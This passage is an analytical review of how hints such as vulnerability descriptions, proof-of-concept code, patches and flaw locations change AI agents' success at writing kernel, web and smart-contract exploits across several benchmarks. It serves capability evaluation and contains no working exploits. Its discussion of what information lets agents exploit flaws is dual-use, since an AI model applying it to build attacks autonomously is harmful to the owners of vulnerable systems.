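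Shapley wrote that his theory inherited the assumption that utility is objective and transferable. Here, that means treating every solved task as worth the same and letting credit move freely between model and hint. A credit of 4.5 tasks doesn't correspond to any particular tasks, and half a solved task has meaning only within this accounting.

### Tasks gained, failures removed and odds

Even the simpler question of which model a PoC helps more has no answer until someone chooses a scale. For Sonnet and Opus, the common choices disagree:

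| Measure of the PoC's help | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tasks solved | 12 | 9 | Sonnet |
| Successes with PoC divided by successes without | 2.7 | 1.6 | Sonnet |
| Net share of remaining failures removed | 12/18 = 67% | 9/11 = 82% | Opus |
| Odds ratio | 8.1 | 9.0 | Opus, slightly |

Opus failed only 11 tasks without a PoC, so it couldn't have matched Sonnet's gain of 12 however useful the PoCs were. The share of remaining failures accounts for this by dividing each model's net gain by the number of tasks it failed without a PoC. The gain is net because a model can also fail with a PoC on a task it solved without one.

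Odds are successes per failure. With the PoC, Sonnet's odds rose from 7:18 to 19:6, a factor of about 8.1, and Opus's rose from 14:11 to 23:2, a factor of about 9.0. On this scale the PoC helped both models about equally, and the interaction almost disappears. But odds ratios become unstable when success rates are close to 100%. If Opus had solved one task fewer with a PoC, its ratio would have been 5.8, well below Sonnet's. Haiku had no successes in either condition, so both its odds ratio and its simple ratio of successes are undefined.

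In epidemiology, two exposures can interact positively on one scale and negatively on another. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) illustrate this in *A Tutorial on Interaction* with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline would give a joint risk of about 1.5%, so the interaction is strongly positive on the difference scale. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. Together they multiplied it by 40.9, which is less than the product of those two factors, about 53, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale.

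VanderWeele and Knol note that whenever two exposures both affect an outcome and don't interact on the difference scale, they must interact on the ratio scale, and the same holds with the scales swapped. A writer who says that a model and a hint "interact" without naming the scale is therefore claiming little more than that both affect the outcome.

For public health decisions, VanderWeele and Knol favour comparing differences rather than ratios. A health service with 100 doses of a drug does the most good by treating the group in which the most additional patients recover, and choosing by ratio can select the wrong group. Differences also suit the question of how many more vulnerabilities become exploitable once PoCs are public. Of these 25, the answer is 12 if all attackers use Sonnet and 9 if they all use Opus. Differences are worse for comparing how skilfully two models use a PoC, because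 they give a lower score to the model that needed less help.

Readers can calculate any of these measures from the four success rates. In epidemiology, Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, complain that authors often don't give readers enough information to calculate them. An agent evaluation that reports only "the PoC raised success by 36 points" has the same problem, because success could have risen from 56% to 92%, as it did for Opus, or from 0% to 36%.

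### Checking which stage the PoC helped with

None of these measures shows how the PoC helped. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, warns that neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism, and the same holds for agents. Opus might have solved nine extra tasks because the PoC saved it the work of triggering the flaw, or because the PoC also showed it something about how to build the primitive. Intermediate results can help distinguish these explanations.

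Jang and colleagues recorded whether each run without a PoC at least caused a confirmed kernel fault. Opus caused one on 21 of the 25 tasks and solved 14 of those, or two thirds. If a PoC supplied only the trigger, Opus would start all 25 tasks from roughly the point it had reached by itself on those 21. At the same two-thirds rate, it would then solve about 17, but with the PoCs it solved 23. The six extra solves suggest that the PoCs also carried information about construction.

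The estimate of 17 assumes that the four tasks Opus hadn't triggered are no easier to finish than the others. This assumption doesn't matter much, because even if a trigger had been enough for Opus to solve all four, the total would have been 18, five short of the actual result.

The same calculation for other models gives a less uniform picture. GPT-5.4 ran in Codex CLI and the other three in Claude Code:

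| Model | Triggered without PoC | Solved without PoC | Expected if the PoC gave only a trigger | Total if every untriggered task were also solved | Solved with PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 14 | 16.7 | 18 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 11.7 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 7.4 | 13 | 12 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Sonnet also did better than a trigger alone could easily explain. GPT-5.4 beat the estimate but not the upper limit, so a trigger might account for its whole gain if the tasks it hadn't triggered were unusually easy to finish. Triggering was clearly not Haiku's only obstacle, since it solved none of the 22 tasks for which the PoCs supplied a working trigger it had lacked.

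The individual tasks provide a more direct check for Opus. Without a PoC, it triggered a kernel fault in seven tasks that it failed to solve. With a PoC, it failed only two tasks in total, so it must have solved at least five of those seven. Since it had already caused a fault in these tasks by itself, something else in the PoC, or something about the second run, made the difference.

Luck is one possible explanation, because each result comes from a single run. Five identical runs of GPT-5.4 with PoCs solved between 8 and 13 tasks, so a rerun of Opus without a PoC would probably have solved some of the seven. But random variation should also have made Opus fail some tasks with a PoC that it had solved without one. One of its two failures with a PoC was a task that no model solved in either condition, so it lost at most one of its original 14. Random variation alone would be unlikely to produce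 so many gains with so few losses.

A looser meaning of "triggered" could explain more. Jang and colleagues group together runs that crash without achieving the goal, including those where the fault is only related to the vulnerability. Some of Opus's seven crashes may have been poor starting points, like the five lines of JavaScript that did nothing useful on the release build of V8. In those cases the PoC may have given Opus a better trigger but no construction information.

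A third possibility is that a PoC helps by saving tool calls, which are limited to 200 per Linux run, and so leaves more for building the primitive. In a transcript from one of the seven tasks, Opus triggered the flaw reliably but then used up its calls without achieving the goal. Providing a PoC didn't lead to success on that task, but the saved calls may have helped on others.

The content of the PoCs also makes it plausible that at least part of the surplus comes from construction information. Jang and colleagues report that a PoC can reveal which object is involved, how memory is allocated, where the crash occurs or in what order steps must happen. Memory allocation and ordering matter for building the primitive as well as for triggering the flaw. To measure that part of the surplus, testers could give Opus more calls without a PoC and, separately, PoCs rewritten to trigger the same flaw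 while revealing as little as possible about memory layout.

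## Experiments that supply or withhold one piece of material

Since 2024, researchers have run agents with and without vulnerability descriptions, proofs of concept and hints about a flaw's location to measure the effect of each. Their results range from a loss to an 80-percentage-point gain, partly because the experiments differed in the agents tested, the other material provided and the amount of effort allowed.

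### A description from the CVE catalogue

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on 15 known flaws in websites, container software and Python packages. Fourteen came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the public register that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a short description. The agent was a 91-line program around OpenAI's GPT-4, with a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. With the description, it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five runs. Without the description, it exploited one (7%).

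Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited nothing even with the description, so Fang and colleagues removed it only for GPT-4.

The 80-point gap depends on allowing five attempts. Averaged over single runs, GPT-4 succeeded 40% of the time with the description. Without it, GPT-4 exploited one flaw, succeeding in at least one and at most five of the 75 runs (1% to 7%). For a single run, the description therefore raised the success rate by 33 to 39 points, less than half the 80-point gap.

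Fang and colleagues conclude that their GPT-4 agent is much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Without the description, the agent still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw were the only obstacle, it should have exploited about two of the five, assuming it found each in just one run, or about four, assuming it found each in every run. One success is below both estimates, so the description may also have helped the agent build the exploit, although five cases are too few to be sure.

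Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, explains the successes differently. He found that the entries for 11 of the flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to public exploits, often only a few lines long. Because the agent could search the web, it may have used the description to look up a finished exploit. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions but no internet access, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain.

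Rohlf showed only that the agent could have copied exploits. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts for ethical reasons and, as Rohlf notes, didn't release the model's outputs either. Memory from training is a less likely explanation, since GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended.

Either way, the experiment measured the combined value of the description and whatever the agent used it to find online. This is a reasonable measure of what an attacker gains when a flaw becomes public, because attackers can search too, but a poor measure of whether GPT-4 can build an exploit from the description alone.

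### When the description doesn't help

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier study, repeated the comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications. In the zero-day setting, the agent got the application's address and a list of eight outcomes that would count as success, such as logging in as the administrator. In the one-day setting, it also got the flaw's catalogue description. Three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, tried each task five times in each setting, with up to 30 steps per run.

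Agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws in the zero-day setting and up to 25% in the one-day setting. The paper's results section and conclusion give these figures, but its introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting. Each figure is the best result among three agents, so the 12-point difference measures the effect of the hint only if the same agent was best in both settings.

AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better over five attempts without the description. According to its logs, it then found flaws that were easier to exploit than the ones described. In a payroll application, for example, it got in through the login form instead of using the described flaw. Whether a hint helps or hurts can depend on the grader. CVE-Bench's grader accepts any of the eight outcomes, whichever flaw produced it, so a description can lower an agent's score by drawing it towards a harder route. ExploitGym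 gives no credit for using a different flaw, so AutoGPT would have lost this advantage under its rules.

This gain is much smaller than the one Fang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models, agents and flaws, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these. Zhu and colleagues do note that the descriptions are often brief and general, which leaves the agent a lot to explore.

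Models have since become much stronger at tasks with hints. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help. The patches served as hints, so measuring their effect would also require the model's success rate without them.

### A PoC added to a description and a patch

Jang and colleagues tested 11 pairs of scaffold and model on all 45 KEX-bench tasks, which cover 40 vulnerabilities. Each pair attempted each task once in each of the two conditions, for a total of 990 runs. Agents could make up to 200 tool calls on Linux tasks and 300 on Windows tasks. The verifier's random targets changed with every run, so exploits built for earlier targets failed when replayed.

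Every agent got the description and the patch. Adding a PoC raised the number of successes from 37 out of 495 (7.5%) to 113 out of 495 (22.8%). The table adds up each pair's Linux and Windows results:

| Scaffold | Model | Solved without PoC (of 45) | Solved with PoC (of 45) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15 | 31 | 16 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 24 | 17 |
| Claude Code | Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
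| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 6 | 19 | 13 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 Mini | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenCode | Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| OpenCode | Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenCode | Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hardly any of these pairs gained close to the average of 15 percentage points. Four pairs account for 58 of the 76 extra successes, and each gained at least 27 points. The five pairs that solved no tasks without a PoC solved only seven between them when given one. Measured by extra tasks solved, a PoC therefore helped most when agents could already solve some tasks without one.

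Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from the PoC in Claude Code. Without a PoC, it stopped on all 45 tasks before using up its tool calls. If it gave up as readily with one, its hint effect of zero may reflect a lack of persistence as much as an inability to use the PoC.

The size of the gain also varied with the kind of task:

| What the agent had to do | Platform | Tasks | Success without PoC | Success with PoC |
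|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak a kernel address | Linux | 9 | 9 of 99 (9%) | 19 of 99 (19%) |
| Redirect execution | Linux | 6 | 13 of 66 (20%) | 26 of 66 (39%) |
| Read a chosen memory object | Linux | 6 | 6 of 66 (9%) | 17 of 66 (26%) |
| Overwrite a chosen memory object | Linux | 4 | 6 of 44 (14%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Write a chosen value to a chosen address | Windows | 20 | 3 of 220 (1%) | 33 of 220 (15%) |

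The largest gain, 27 points, was on tasks that involve overwriting a memory object, for which a PoC's information about memory allocation is useful. But there are only four such tasks, so one or two unusually helpful PoCs could have produced much of the gain.

Success rose elevenfold on Windows and a little over twofold on Linux, but the gain in percentage points was smaller on Windows (14 against 17). The larger ratio therefore doesn't mean that PoCs are more useful on Windows. Jang and colleagues also warn that the platforms differ in the primitives required, access to source code, tools and call limits.

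### What the kernel PoCs contributed

Jang and colleagues describe what a PoC can reveal but don't list what each one contains. One PoC may only crash the kernel, while another may arrange memory almost as an exploit needs it. The measured gain is therefore an average over hints of unequal strength, and the published results don't show how much the stronger ones contributed.

A PoC also helped more when little work remained after the trigger. Two Windows flaws lead fairly directly to the required write, and agents with a PoC solved them more often than most other flaws. Even with PoCs, the strongest pairs failed on 11 of the 20 Windows flaws. The unsolved flaws required precise control of memory layout, exact timing or several preconditions.

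In a side study, Jang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, complete public exploits for 16 Linux flaws and had it turn them into benchmark tasks that each test a single primitive. It produced at least one result that passed the verifier for 10 of the 16 flaws, but reproduced only 9 of the 20 combinations of flaw and primitive that human experts had chosen for those flaws.

These figures aren't comparable with Opus's 23 out of 25 on the Linux tasks with PoCs, because here Opus also had to choose the primitive and set up the task. They do show that a complete exploit doesn't solve the task by itself. The public exploits were written to take over a machine, so the agent had to extract one intermediate effect and aim it at a random target.

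Each result in the main experiment comes from a single run, so gains of one or two tasks could be luck. Jang and colleagues repeated only the GPT-5.4 runs with PoCs, five times on each platform. The worst repeat on each platform solved 8 tasks on Linux and 3 on Windows, 11 in total, compared with 6 in the original run without PoCs. So GPT-5.4's gain is probably real, although the Windows repeats used a revised prompt and nobody measured how much the model's results vary without PoCs.

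If a model remembers a public PoC from training, it effectively has the hint in both conditions, and the experiment underestimates how much the PoC would help a model that had never seen it. Only three of the 40 vulnerabilities became public after the training cutoff of any tested model whose cutoff is documented, too few to estimate the size of this error.

### Telling agents where the flaw is

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark, built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, that tests whether agents can detect, patch and exploit about 120 serious smart-contract flaws drawn from 40 security audits. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, hints about a flaw's location raised exploit success from 63% to 96% and patching success from 39% to 94%. The EVMbench researchers concluded that the main difficulty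 is finding flaws in large codebases.

Hints raised patching scores by 55 percentage points and exploitation scores by 33, but exploitation had less room to improve. The hints removed about 90% of the failures in both cases. The exploit tests contain only 24 flaws, so 33 points is about eight flaws.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, cite slightly different exploit figures, 65.2% and 95.7%, from another version of the EVMbench paper. They also describe the hints differently, calling them "human-provided context" for exploitation and reporting that GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on patching when told which mechanism was broken. Naming the mechanism reveals the flaw's cause as well as its location, so some of the gain may come from explaining the flaw to the agent. That would weaken the case that finding the flaw was the main difficulty.

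Peng and colleagues dispute that conclusion more directly. They collected 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. Five agents each had six hours per attack and worked without hints on a copy of the blockchain from just before it happened. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. Yet in a separate detection test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents with a usable result.

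If finding the flaw were the only serious obstacle, Opus 4.6 should have exploited at least a few of those 13. Something else clearly stopped it, and Peng and colleagues mention unfamiliar links between contracts and long sequences of dependent steps. But they didn't run the exploit test with the flaw revealed, so we don't know whether success on these incidents would have stayed at zero or risen substantially with that hint.

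The data agents are given at the start may affect their success as much as the difficulty of the flaws does. The SCONE-bench agents started with data such as token balances, and the best three models together exploited 56% of the newer contracts without a description. The agents in the study by Peng and colleagues had to gather the state of the blockchain themselves.

Scores without hints can also differ a lot between studies of the same tasks. OpenAI reports 71.0% on EVMbench's exploit tests for GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI. Peng and colleagues ran the same model in the same scaffold and got 41% to 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. The gap is at least 21 points, almost two thirds of the reported hint effect. Comparing one team's score with hints to another team's score without them could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the hint effect.

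The benchmark may also contain invalid tasks. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the dataset and found at least four flaws labelled high severity that can't be exploited in practice. Impossible tasks usually make a hint look less useful, because agents fail them with or without the hint. Such tasks probably had little effect on the exploit result, since agents with hints succeeded on almost everything.

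### An agent's own failed attempts as a hint

A hint can also come from the agent's earlier work. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at a 2026 security conference, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on 28 challenges from hacking competitions. The agents identified nearly all the flaws, but Claude Code solved only 11 challenges and Codex CLI only 16. For eight of the hardest, the researchers gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five more challenges.

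The logs count as hints here because they contain task-specific information, but no person or other model supplied it. An agent with enough memory could have retained the same information. The gain therefore shows what the model can do when it builds on its earlier work, and an attacker could get the same benefit by saving the logs and trying again.

Part of the increase may also be a selection effect. The researchers chose these challenges because the agents had done badly on them, and some of that was probably bad luck. New attempts without the logs would probably succeed slightly more than 2% of the time. Running such attempts alongside those with the logs would show how much of the increase came from the logs.

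### How the budget changes the hint effect

A hint can be worth a lot at one budget and little at another, even if its contents and the model stay the same. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task in a single run with a hint and a 5% chance without it. If runs are independent and p is the chance of success in one run, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Runs allowed | Success with hint | Success without hint | Hint effect (points) |
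|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 5.0% | 35.0 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 22.6% | 69.6 |
| 20 | 100.0% | 64.2% | 35.8 |
| 50 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 7.7 |

The hint's effect doubles between one run and five, then almost disappears by 50. All four figures are correct, but a tester who published only one could make the hint look essential or nearly worthless. If the agent can't succeed without the hint, however, the gap never closes. Testing at several run budgets can therefore help distinguish a hint that saves effort from one that supplies something the agent can't work out alone.

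How much extra runs help depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. In the repeated runs with PoCs, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 24% of the 20 Windows tasks per run. If all the tasks had been equally hard, five runs should have solved about 15 of them at least once, but they solved only 7. Most of the other 13 were probably far beyond its ability. On Linux, it averaged 10 of 25 tasks per run and solved 21 at least once, close to the 23 expected under the same assumption. Extra attempts could therefore make up for a weaker hint much more on the Linux tasks than on the Windows ones.

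More time within a run can also partly substitute for a hint. When Fujiwara and colleagues reran the unsolved challenges with a two-hour limit instead of a one-hour limit, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23. They gave the agents no new information, but some of the gain may come from the additional attempts rather than the longer limit.

In an experiment on container isolation, hints helped most at small token budgets. At larger budgets, they still helped one model but hardly helped another.

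A larger budget makes no difference if the agent doesn't use it. In the study by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 took an average of 21 actions without the description and 24 with it, although the task required more work without the description. They suspect that GPT-4's limited context window was partly responsible. The 7% success rate without the description therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have succeeded after a long search.

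Jang and colleagues saw something similar with PoCs. Only 9% of the failed Linux runs and 16% of the failed Windows runs used at least 90% of their tool calls. They reran five failed Windows tasks with a limit of 600 calls, and GPT-5.4 solved one of them, on call 317. The new prompt also urged the model to persist, and the system automatically restarted it when it stopped, so the extra calls may not explain the success.

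### What an on/off comparison can identify

If testers change only the hint and run enough attempts, the difference in success measures how much that hint helps that agent on those tasks at that budget. Applying the result to another agent is risky because gains vary between agents, from 0 to 17 tasks in KEX-bench.

The value of a piece of material also depends on what the agent already has. GPT-4 gained 80 points from a description when it had no other information about the flaw, while Opus 4.6 gained 36 points from a PoC when it already had a description and a patch. The larger gain doesn't mean that descriptions are more valuable than PoCs. A PoC might have helped GPT-4 more than the description did, and a description might have added almost nothing for Opus, since it already had the patch.

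The comparison also doesn't show which part of the hint helped. To find out, testers have to vary what the PoC contains as well as whether the agent gets one.

The right baseline depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether to publish a PoC for a flaw whose patch is already public should give agents the patch in both conditions, because attackers will have it either way. If no patch exists, neither condition should include one, and the PoC could help agents much more.

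## Experiments with graded levels of help

An on/off comparison tests one hint against one baseline. To compare several hints, testers can build a hint ladder, in which each level gives the agent everything from the level below plus one more item. The rise in success rate between two neighbouring levels estimates how much the new item helps an agent that already has the earlier ones.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, built a ladder that later benchmarks have adapted. Each of their 1,507 tasks asks an agent to write a PoC for a known memory flaw. The PoC must crash the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed one, so CyberGym tests whether an agent can trigger a flaw, not whether it can build an exploit. GPT-4.1, working in a scaffold called OpenHands, attempted the tasks at all four levels:

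| Level | What the level adds | Success | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code only | 3.5% | |
| 1 | A text description of the flaw | 9.4% | 5.9 |
| 2 | A crash log showing which functions were running | 13.1% | 3.7 |
| 3 | The patch diff and the fixed source code | 17.1% | 4.0 |

The patch added 4 points, but it might have added more if the agent had received it first. The median patch in CyberGym changes seven lines in a single file, so a patch usually shows where the flaw is. By level 3, the agent already had much of that information from the description and the crash log.

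The gain from level 0 to level 1 also reflects knowing which flaw to look for, because only the intended flaw counts and the agent isn't told which one that is at level 0. Wang, Shi and colleagues dropped flaws whose developers had described the fix too vaguely, so the 5.9-point gain reflects the value of a fairly good description.

On the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, the agent succeeded on 5 at level 0 and 8 at level 1, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. A description may help less when the flaw can't have been in the model's training data, but a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

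### How the order changes the values

Suppose an agent solves 10 of 100 tasks with no hints, 40 when it knows where the flaw is, 35 when it has a description, and 45 when it has both. Testers could build two ladders from these hints:

| Order | Gain from location | Gain from description |
|---|---|---|
| Location first | 30 | 5 |
| Description first | 10 | 25 |

Both ladders start at 10 and end at 45, but the first makes the location look six times as valuable as the description, and the second makes the description look two and a half times as valuable as the location. This happens because the hints overlap. A good description usually includes the flaw's rough location, and the gain from that shared information is counted toward whichever hint comes first.

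When hints that depend on each other are given one at a time, the later hint appears to account for all of the improvement. For example, if an agent needs both a server's address and its password, whichever it receives first appears worthless because the agent can't log in until it has both.

A ladder that adds three items one at a time tests four of the eight possible combinations and follows one of the six possible orders. It takes about half as much testing as covering every combination, but testers can't calculate Shapley values from the results.

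### Plans and partial solutions

Some evaluations with graded help guide the agent through the task instead of describing the flaw. Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, has guided subtasks, which are questions that lead the agent step by step to the answer. The questions themselves reveal some of the steps, so success on the subtasks doesn't show that the agent could have planned those steps itself. BountyBench, which covers 40 flaws in real software, instead varies how much information the agent gets about the flaw it is looking for.

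For its 2025 system cards, OpenAI tested agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The agent attempted the ranges without hints, with a rough plan, and with partial solver code, part of a program that carries out the attack. An agent that fails without hints but succeeds with the plan can probably carry out the steps but not choose them. If it succeeds only with the code, it may have trouble carrying out the steps, choosing them or both, because the code also reveals much of the plan.

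According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the cyber range tests whether models can conduct "fully end-to-end cyber operations" in an emulated network. Only success in the unaided condition would show that they can.

### Web applications and company networks

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) has two sets of graded help levels, one for web tasks and one for post-exploitation tasks. In the web tasks, agents look for 110 flaws in 15 real applications, such as WordPress, without access to the source code. In the post-exploitation tasks, they start at the edge of one of eight simulated company networks and try to take over as many machines as possible.

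| Level | Web tasks | Post-exploitation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The address of the application | The entry points to the network |
| 1 | Also the URL of each flaw | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific weaknesses and the machines that have them |

Six agents each ran three times at every level, with up to 150 steps per web application and 500 per network. The table gives the percentage of flaws or network targets on which an agent succeeded in at least one of its three runs. The last row is calculated from the published results.

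| Model and scaffold | Web 0 | Web 1 | Web 2 | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 28.2 | 47.3 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 26.4 | 34.5 | 38.2 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 15.5 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 18.2 | 30.0 | 43.6 | 19.5 | 14.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 20.9 | 33.6 | 41.8 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
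| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 8.2 | 18.2 | 17.3 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Average | 19.5 | 31.7 | 35.0 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 36.2 |

On average, the URLs raised success on the web tasks by 12.12 percentage points, and the flaw types raised it by another 3.33. In the networks, the map added 0.00 points and the list of weaknesses added 13.42. For single runs, the URLs raised success on the web tasks by an average of 8.9 points, and the flaw types added 1.1. In the networks, the map lowered single-run success by an average of 0.9 points, and the list of weaknesses raised it by 9.1.

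Liu and colleagues conclude that finding the vulnerable URL is one of the main bottlenecks in the web tasks. GPT-5.5's runs without hints support this, since it found 35% of the flaws that take two interactions to reach from the starting page but 11% of those that take six.

But most failures seem to have another cause. At level 2, the agents know where every flaw is and what type it is, yet on average they still miss 65% of the flaws in all three runs. Some flaws may be too hard for them to exploit. They may also run out of steps, since each application has about seven flaws and the step limit allows only around 20 steps for each. Repeating level 2 with a higher limit would show how much this matters.

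The list of URLs also helps in ways that have little to do with exploration. It has an entry for every flaw, so the agent learns how many there are. It also steers the agent towards flaws in the benchmark, the only ones that count towards its score. During the tests, agents sometimes found real flaws outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular tool for building AI image workflows.

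Telling models the flaw type raised scores by 3.33 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek gained 13.6 points and Qwen 8.2, while three of the six models did slightly worse. GPT-5.5 fell from 52 flaws to 48, which could be chance because its results vary a lot between runs. Of the 31 flaws it exploited without hints, it exploited 14 in only one of its three runs.

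The map's average gain is exactly zero partly by coincidence. The published best-of-three rates correspond to 41 scored targets. With the map, Qwen gained control of three more of these targets, DeepSeek two fewer and Kimi one fewer, while the other three models' totals did not change.

A map of the network probably helps an agent little. It doesn't help the agent take over a machine at the edge of the network, which the agent must do before it can reach the machines behind it. The map also doesn't show which machines are vulnerable, and 113 of the 156 are decoys. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

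The two ladders reveal different information at the same level. In the web applications, agents learn where the flaws are at level 1 and what they are at level 2, while in the networks they learn both at level 2. In both cases, the large gain comes when the agents learn which targets are vulnerable. The gains therefore do not establish that agents mainly need help finding flaws in web applications and exploiting them in networks. A network level that named the vulnerable machines but not their weaknesses would show how much of the 13.42 points comes from location alone.

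Some of the network gain may also come from help linking the steps of an attack. In one network, agents took over a company wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the login details they needed to continue. Level 2 hints can include where to find leaked login details, which would do part of this search for them.

Liu and colleagues excluded 12 of Opus 4.7's network runs because the model refused to continue for safety reasons. If it refused more often at some levels of help than at others, its gains partly reflect which runs remained.

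### Public vulnerability records

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, tested how much 17 models benefit from the public records of a flaw. The models had no tools and didn't interact with a target. They received the records in a prompt and wrote a PoC program in reply. There were six levels:

| Level | Description | CVE identifier | National Vulnerability Database entry | GitHub security advisory | Other GitHub material |
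|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | | | | |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | | | |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Scores rose substantially from level 2 to level 3, then levelled off. The later records may largely repeat the earlier ones, which would fit the overlap in the location and description example.

Level 4 replaces the database entry with the advisory, so the change from level 3 to level 4 compares two hints and doesn't measure the value of adding one. But levels 2 to 5 cover all four combinations of the two hints, so testers can add them in either order and calculate the interaction between them. The main analysis by Chen and colleagues doesn't do this.

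The scores also don't measure whether the programs work. GPT-5.2 compared each program with a published exploit and gave it up to 26 points on eight criteria. Only 5 points are for targeting the right flaw in the right way, while others are for avoiding side effects or documenting the code. A hint could therefore raise a model's score without making its program more likely to work. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested. At level 5, it scored 16.12 points on the 46 flaws that allow remote code execution, second to OpenAI's o3 with 16.96.

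GPT-5 scored only 4.10 on the same flaws, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 6.58. More than half of GPT-5's points came from the one criterion on which the judge could credit an answer without an exploit, so GPT-5 probably often failed to provide one. In the researchers' early tests, it refused more than 82% of requests for exploits, and extra records can do little to help when a model refuses.

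Chen and colleagues also tested how training a model changes its scores when the level of help is fixed. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,500 flaws with records at level 5, then tested it at the same level. Its score on remote code execution rose from 6.58 to 9.38, but its score on 22 flaws that allow access to files outside the intended folder fell from 13.53 to 10.18.

### The least help that produces success

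Testers can record the lowest level of help at which an agent succeeds on each task, rather than how often it succeeds at each level. This measure is easy to interpret. A model that needs only the vulnerability's location is closer to attacking alone than one that needs a plan and half the code, even if both eventually succeed.

If extra help never turned a success into a failure, CyberGym's results would directly show how much help GPT-4.1 needs. It would solve 3.5% of the tasks with only the source code, another 5.9% with a description, 3.7% more with a crash log added, and 4.0% more with a patch as well. It would fail the other 82.9% even with all three.

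With few runs per level, however, the measure can make useless hints look useful. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving any task at each of three levels, so the hints make no difference at all. Testers run it once at level 0, then move up a level each time it fails:

| Lowest level with a success | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 21.0% |
| 2 | 14.7% |
| None | 34.3% |

The agent appears to need a hint for about 36% of the tasks, when it only needed another attempt. To avoid this error, testers can run the agent several times at every level of help and record the lowest level at which it succeeds in, say, half of its runs. They can also give the agent the same number of attempts without hints and count the extra tasks it solves.

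### Counting help in bits

Levels of help have no common unit, so needing level 2 in AgentCyberRange isn't comparable with needing level 2 in CyberGym, and one level may reveal much more than the next. One way to address this is to measure help in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose an agent proposes eight possible next steps and an expert picks the best one, telling the agent nothing else. The choice supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers can single out one of eight options. If the expert does this four times in a run, the total is at most 12 bits. An agent that succeeds with 3 bits of help is closer to working alone than one that needs 12.

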